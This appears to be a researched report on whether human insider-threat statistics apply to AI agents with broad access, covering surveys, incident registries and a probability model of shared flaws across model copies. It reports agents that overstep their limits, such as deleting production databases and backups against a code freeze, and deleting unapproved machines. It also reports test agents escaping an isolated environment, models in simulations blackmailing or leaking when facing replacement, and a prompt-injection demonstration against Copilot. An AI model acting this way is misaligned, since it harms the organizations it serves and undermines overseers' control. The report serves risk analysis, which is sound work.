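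Desjardins and the British government both had written rules on protecting information. The Canadian commissioner lists 13 such policies and standards at Desjardins. British government guidance from June 2021, eight months before the official sent the file, told officials to check spreadsheets for hidden tabs, columns and rows before sharing them. The ministry was handling thousands of sensitive applications in spreadsheets at the time, and it introduced a purpose-built system three months after the file was sent.

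Britain's data protection regulator accepted that the ministry had policies designed to address the risk and was working fast because lives were in danger. But the Defence Committee called the leak a "foreseeable systemic failure", citing poor training, high staff turnover and the earlier leak of 2021. The committee has the better argument, because a rule that depends on a hurried official remembering to look for hidden data will eventually fail. If the software exported only the selected applicants, the official would not have to remember to check.

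Coinbase had a harder problem, because support agents need to see customers' files to help them. An employer can limit how many files an agent opens and investigate when agents open files for customers who have not asked for help. Coinbase announced a new support hub in the United States and other defenses. Moving the work there may make bribery harder, but an American agent with the same access could copy the same data.

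The organizations were also poor at detecting the incidents. Coinbase's executives learned of theirs from the criminals, Desjardins from the police, and the ministry from a Facebook post and journalists. Though nobody was trying to hide the ministry's mistake, it took 18 months to come to light, compared with five months at Coupang.

### One disaster and the averages

Adding Coupang to the 354 organizations in the Ponemon Institute's 2026 study would raise their average annual cost of insider incidents from $19.5 million to about $23.6 million. That one incident would also nearly double the average cost of the study's more than 2,200 malicious incidents, from $742,000 to about $1.4 million.

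Coupang's size explains only part of the difference. Its $1.5 billion is about 6% of annual revenue, while the typical incident in Romanosky's study of public records cost about 0.4%.

The British unit that handled the Afghan applications shows the same imbalance within one workplace. It had 49 data breaches between 2021 and 2025, and only seven were serious enough that the ministry had to notify the regulator. Even if the other 48 cost nothing, the February 2022 leak alone would bring the average cost per breach to about £17 million at the ministry's estimate. The median was probably close to zero. Other organizations can't assume that one in 49 of their own breaches would be a disaster, because the unit's record attracted attention only after the leak.

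## What the figures suggest about AI agents with broad access

Nobody has published a reliable figure for how often AI agents harm the organizations that use them. In security vendors' surveys, the share of organizations reporting an agent-related incident or breach ranges from 20% to 88%, and a large study found 11 hard-to-reverse harms in 20,574 coding sessions. The record of human insiders helps estimate how much damage an agent could do, because that depends heavily on access, but it is a poor guide to how often agents will do damage. One reason is that a thousand agents may be copies of one model and fail together.

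### Leaks, attacks and harm by agents

Reports on AI and insider risk often combine leaks by employees, attacks by outsiders, and harm that agents cause using permissions people gave them. Only the last is comparable to harm caused by insiders.

An employee who pastes a contract into a chatbot is the insider, and the chatbot is only where the data went. *BlackFog warns approved AI tools expose sensitive data* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a survey by BlackFog, a security company, of 400 IT security decision-makers at large British and American companies, 47% of whom had experienced a leak of sensitive data through AI tools. Of the organizations that had a data incident, 77% said it involved a company-approved tool. Much of this exposure may therefore break no rule, unlike the unauthorized use that Verizon tracks.

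Outsiders' use of AI is a separate problem, because it can harm companies that have no AI agents. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) reports a 56% increase in AI-driven attacks, mostly deepfake impersonations and AI-enabled malware.

An outsider can also turn a company's own agent against it by planting instructions in something the agent reads, a technique called prompt injection. In June 2025, researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak data even if the user never clicked on the email. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) classifies this as a demonstration because nobody documented harm to a customer. Counting such an agent as an insider raises the same problem as counting stolen logins as insider incidents.

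The registry by Kumar and colleagues, whose employer sells agent-security products, lists 487 publicly disclosed AI events and vulnerabilities up to September 5, 2026. An agent acted in 380 of them. In most of the others, the AI system was a target or a person acted on its output. Of the 380, 82 had no trigger from an attacker, and 44 of those involved physical machines that do not use generative AI. That leaves only 38 records, or 8% of the registry, in which a generative AI agent went wrong without an attacker. Someone suffered real harm in 34 of them.

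### What organizations report in surveys

Most of the findings on AI agents in the Ponemon Institute's 2026 insider study concern attitudes. According to DTEX, the study's sponsor, 19% of organizations classify AI agents as equivalent to human insiders, and nearly half have little or no visibility into what their agents do. DTEX also reports that 44% expect malicious use of agents to increase the risk of data theft, but a person who directs an agent to steal is an ordinary malicious insider or an outsider.

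DTEX does not report the number or cost of incidents that agents caused. The study has no category for them, so an interviewee whose colleague's agent deleted a folder might have called it negligence or left it out. The institute also finished its interviews in September 2025, before most of the recorded agent incidents.

Newer surveys do cover incidents, but their results are hard to reconcile. In NeuralTrust's *The State of AI Agent Security 2026* (2026), one in five organizations reported at least one agent-related breach. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry association, found that 65% of organizations had at least one agent-related incident in a year, based on 418 responses from January 2026. According to Enterprise DNA, AvePoint surveyed 750 IT leaders, and 88.4% reported an agent-related breach.

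NeuralTrust and AvePoint both sell security products. Token Security, which sells agent security, paid for the Cloud Security Alliance survey and helped write the questions. Growth in the use of agents can't by itself explain a rise from 20% to 88% in about six months, although agents did spread quickly in early 2026. The surveys covered different groups of people and different topics, and they combine agents' own failures with attacks. About half of the affected organizations in AvePoint's survey reported that malicious or untrusted inputs had manipulated an agent, which should mostly be counted as attacks by outsiders.

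Oddly, no respondent in the Token-funded survey reported an incident without a material business impact. In most other records of security incidents, small events are the majority, and the British government's survey found a median cost of £0. Perhaps respondents counted only incidents that did harm, or the questionnaire made it awkward to answer "no impact". The insurer Resilience, by contrast, traced none of its recent losses to misused agents. Both results can be right if the incidents cost little or its policies did not cover them.

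In another Cloud Security Alliance survey, commissioned by the agent-security company Zenity, only 8% of respondents said their agents never exceed their intended permissions. An agent can exceed its permissions without causing damage, so the other 92% would include a respondent whose agent read one folder too many as well as one whose agent wiped a server. It may also include respondents who were unsure.

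### Agents that deleted or exposed data

In July 2025, a coding agent on Replit, a platform for building software, deleted a live database. According to Kumar and colleagues, the user had declared a code freeze and repeatedly told the agent not to change anything. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) cites a post by Replit's chief executive saying that an agent "in development deleted data from the production database". An agent working on a development version did not need permission to delete live data.

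A similar failure did more damage at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026) describes how an agent running in Cursor, a code editor, had a problem with its credentials in a test environment. It then sent a command to the live infrastructure that deleted the company's production database and its backups. The deletion took nine seconds, according to *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026). Customers' reservations disappeared, and recovery took more than two days. PocketOS relied partly on a three-month-old copy stored elsewhere, so it permanently lost some recent data.

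In September 2026, the security company Glow reported that coding agents had also exposed more than 13,000 screenshots from 343 companies by putting them in public code repositories (Corvin, 2026, *AI agents leak 13K screenshots from 343 tech firms*). Some showed customer records or unreleased features. The average was only about 38 images per company, but the same kind of mistake occurred at hundreds of unconnected companies.

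Other recent reports have weaker evidence. *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026) covers a report that an agent erased the final cut of a Swedish reality competition. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* says that users accused OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol of deleting files and production data in July 2026, and that one of them acknowledged running it in a mode with full access to his computer.

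Halamish and Tokarev, who work for the data security company Cyera, counted 188 incidents up to May 2026 in which AI systems harmed an organization with no outside attacker. Their categories add up to 218, a difference they do not explain. Their count ends earlier than the registry's but is about five times as large (188 compared with 38), partly because the rules for inclusion differ. Some of Cyera's examples are bug reports by individual users.

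The most widely discussed incident of 2026 does not fit the insider comparison well. In July, OpenAI disclosed that agents it was testing had left an isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Cyera's *The Helpful Agent Problem Part III* (2026) calls this "the shape of the AI insider", but Hugging Face had never given the agents access, so for Hugging Face it was an outside intrusion. OpenAI had also deliberately relaxed its safeguards for the test. The incident is evidence of what capable agents can do, but not of how ordinary agents use the permissions they have.

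### Why there is no rate of harm per agent

Calculating how often AI agents cause harm requires a count of harmful incidents and a count of the agents, tasks or hours in which they could have happened. For most kinds of AI harm, the usage data for the second count either do not exist or are not public, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026). Public incident databases give only a lower bound on the harm. Kumar and colleagues warn that their counts cannot be used to estimate how often agents fail.

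A growing count of incidents is easy to misread without usage data. Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 public cases between January and November 2025, then a sharp increase from December that coincided with the spread of coding agents. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of AI insurance, concludes that use of AI is growing substantially faster than incidents. If use grows tenfold while incidents triple, for example, the rate per use falls by 70%. But the insurance study has only three annual data points, measures mainly consumer use, and mixes near misses with actual harm, so it can't establish that agents at work are getting safer.

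The nearest thing to a measured rate comes from software development. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analyzed logs of 20,574 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents. Using a language model, they identified 16,118 episodes where a developer objected to what the agent had done. In about 90% of these, the only harm was lost effort or trust. In 1,361 the agent did damage that was easy to reverse, and in 11 it did damage that was hard to reverse. The hard-to-reverse cases included publishing a release without confirmation and deleting work that the developer had not yet saved to the project's history.

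Eleven hard-to-reverse harms in 20,574 sessions is about one in 1,900. At that rate, a developer who ran ten sessions every working day would have roughly one such harm a year. Allowing only for chance, the true rate could be anywhere from about one in 1,000 to one in 3,700.

The labels and the sample are larger sources of uncertainty. The language model's ratings of damage severity matched those of human experts only 64% of the time, so the count of 11 could easily be off by several in either direction. The count also leaves out harm that the developer never noticed or mentioned. The logs come from developers who chose to make them public, and someone was usually there to object, so a company that leaves agents running overnight can't assume that the same rate applies.

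OpenAI has far more data on its own agents. According to IT Brief, it monitored tens of millions of internal coding runs over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, and none triggered the most severe kind. That is at most about one alert per 10,000 runs, and many of the alerts came from deliberate tests. But alerts don't measure damage, and the figures come from one company that builds the models and watches them closely.

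Any measured rate may also become outdated quickly, because a software update can replace all of a company's agents in an afternoon, while its workforce changes gradually. OpenAI found, for example, that GPT-5.6 goes beyond the user's intent more often than GPT-5.5 did, though still rarely.

### The case for treating agents as insiders

Agents, like employees, work inside an organization's defenses with valid credentials. A firewall would not have protected PocketOS, because the destructive command came from a program the company was running. Cyera makes this argument in a series that promotes its own product for controlling agents, but incidents caused by people support it. The harm at Desjardins and the Ministry of Defence depended on how much data one person could reach, and the harm to the databases at Replit and PocketOS likewise depended on how much an agent could reach.

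Most recorded harm by agents is unintended, as it is with people. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) examined 547 confirmed failures of coding agents and found that the most serious ones arose in ordinary tasks, without any attack or misuse.

The closest human counterparts are probably the "over-ambitious" employees and "samaritans" in the typologies that Homoliak and colleagues reviewed, who break rules to get a job done. In one of OpenAI's internal cases, which eWeek describes, a user approved the deletion of three named virtual machines. The agent could not find them, so it deleted three others without asking. If an employee did this, it would be neither theft nor just a mistake. Violating a developer's explicit constraint was also the most common problem in the study by Tang and colleagues, at 38% of episodes.

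*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) argues that the most dangerous human insiders have sincerely adopted a slightly wrong version of the organization's goals, and that an agent with subtly wrong goals is like them. The description may fit some agents, but the claim about people is doubtful. Many of the employees in CERT's cases wanted money, revenge or a better job, and few seem to have misunderstood what their employer wanted.

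Some evidence suggests that wider permissions lead to worse damage. Agents that developers ran from the command line did 31% of their damage to the wider project and 8% to outside systems such as live services. For agents built into a code editor, the figures were 13% and 2%. Tang and colleagues attribute the difference to the broader reach of command-line agents, but caution that the tools and tasks also differed.

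Most of the gap in harm rates between autonomous agents and assistants in the registry comes from how the events came to light. Real harm occurred in 54% of the records involving fully autonomous generative agents and 8% of those involving assistants, but the assistant records are largely researchers' demonstrations, which rarely hurt anyone. When Kumar and colleagues adjusted the whole catalog for how each event came to light, the figures were 45% for autonomous agents and 42% for assistants.

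The comparison is also useful because employers already know how to limit employees' access and close old accounts. But only 21% of the organizations in the Token-funded survey had a formal process for retiring agents. An agent that keeps its credentials after its project ends is a risk for the same reason as a dismissed administrator whose login still works.

### Where the comparison fails

Agents can do damage much faster than most people. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* covers an allegation that Anthropic's Claude Code deleted more than 460 files a second. The insiders in CERT's study of financial fraud went unnoticed for almost 32 months on average, which gave auditors time to find them. People can also use software to do damage quickly, as a saboteur did in 2002 with a logic bomb that deleted 10 billion files. But the saboteur had to plan that attack, while an agent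 can do similar damage during routine work.

An agent that makes fewer mistakes per action than an employee can still make more mistakes overall if it does much more work. An employee who sends 20 emails a day and misaddresses one in 10,000 will misaddress one about every two years. An agent that misaddresses only one in 100,000 but sends 20,000 a day will misaddress one about every five days.

Deterrence is also much weaker for agents. Most employees have a salary, a reputation and their freedom to lose, and the fear of losing them presumably keeps human malice rare. These threats have no obvious effect on an agent, so an employer has to rely on how the developer trained the model and on the agent's permissions.

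In principle, an agent's actions are easier to investigate than an employee's. A company can record every command an agent issues. Researchers can also recreate an agent's incident to see whether it happens again, as *Replication of Agentic Security Events* does, but they cannot rerun an employee's theft. In practice, many companies lack the records. Help Net Security's *The $19.5 million insider risk problem* notes that AI browsers and agents carry out tasks that bypass traditional logging. Even with conversation logs, Tang and colleagues could not determine the cause of 27% of the episodes they studied.

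Intent is harder to assign to an AI agent than to a person. If an employee had deleted Replit's database after repeated instructions to change nothing, a court might infer malice. An agent might do the same because it lost the instruction, misread the situation or had a goal that conflicted with the user's, and there is no accepted way to decide which of these counts as negligence. In 2025, Anthropic tested models as potential insider threats in simulated companies, and some resorted to blackmail or leaked documents when they faced replacement or a conflict of goals. The scenarios were built to provoke such behavior, so the results show that it is possible but do not provide an incident rate.

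### A thousand employees and a thousand copies

For anyone applying human statistics to AI agents, the most important difference is that agents can share a flaw. *GDM AI Control Roadmap* (2026), on controlling AI inside Google DeepMind, puts insider threats at under 0.1% of human employees but warns that nearly all deployed agents could be insider threats.

Suppose each of 1,000 employees has a 0.1% chance of committing a harmful act in a given year, independently of the others. The expected number of acts is 1,000 × 0.001, or one. The chance that nobody commits one is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one is about 63%. The chance of ten or more in the same year is roughly one in ten million.

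If 1,000 copies of one model replaced the employees, a single flaw in the model could make every copy commit the act that year. If the chance of such a flaw is 0.1%, and no copy commits the act without it, the expected number of acts is still one, but the company will have either none or 1,000.

Real agents would usually fall in between, because copies do different tasks. For example, there might be a 1% chance of a flaw that affects only the one copy in ten that meets a certain situation. The expected number of affected copies is again one.

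| | Expected acts per year | Chance of at least one | Average number of acts if any occur |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 employees, independent | 1 | 63% | 1.6 |
| 1,000 copies, flaw affects one in ten | 1 | 1% | 100 |
| 1,000 copies, flaw affects all | 1 | 0.1% | 1,000 |

A year without incidents is therefore much better evidence about the employees than about the copies. If each employee's risk were 0.3% instead of 0.1%, a clean year would happen only about 5% of the time, so a company that has one can be fairly confident the risk is below 0.3%. But a 10% chance that the copies share a flaw would still produce a clean year 90% of the time, however many copies the company ran, because they are all the same model.

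The difference also matters to insurers, which rely on their clients not all having losses at the same time. The screenshot leak involved little data at each company but affected 343 companies. A more serious flaw in a popular agent could lead many clients to file claims in the same week.

One advantage of shared flaws is that the first incident is a warning about every copy. If the 100 acts in the middle row were spread evenly over the year, they would come about four days apart. A company that stopped all its agents within a day of the first act would probably prevent nearly all the others. That would not work if the same event, such as a software update, triggered every copy at once.

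Employees' mistakes are not fully independent either. At Desjardins, several people in one department copied confidential files to the same open folder. But a thousand employees would very rarely make the same mistake on the same day.

### Which human figures carry over

Of the evidence on human insiders, the findings about what happens after an incident apply best to AI agents. Customers whose birth dates leak need the same letters and credit monitoring whether a clerk or an agent exposed the data. Losses from agent incidents will probably be uneven too, with most incidents costing little and a few costing a great deal.

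Rates of human insider incidents do not carry over to AI agents, because they depend on the number of employees and an agent does not correspond to any fixed number of them. Australia's ratio of 5.7 errors to each malicious act depends on investigators being able to tell the two apart, which may not be possible with an agent. The Ponemon Institute's average of 67 days to contain an incident would be a poor benchmark for a deletion that takes nine seconds.

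There are hardly any figures on how often people cause the kind of damage that agents seem to cause most often. Halamish and Tokarev recorded 65 incidents in which agents deleted data or code, and 22 in which they exposed data or secrets. Verizon's count of human mistakes consists almost entirely of exposures. Administrators have been deleting the wrong database for decades, but nobody has counted how often. A company that wants to know whether its agents are more dangerous than its staff would first have to count such deletions itself.
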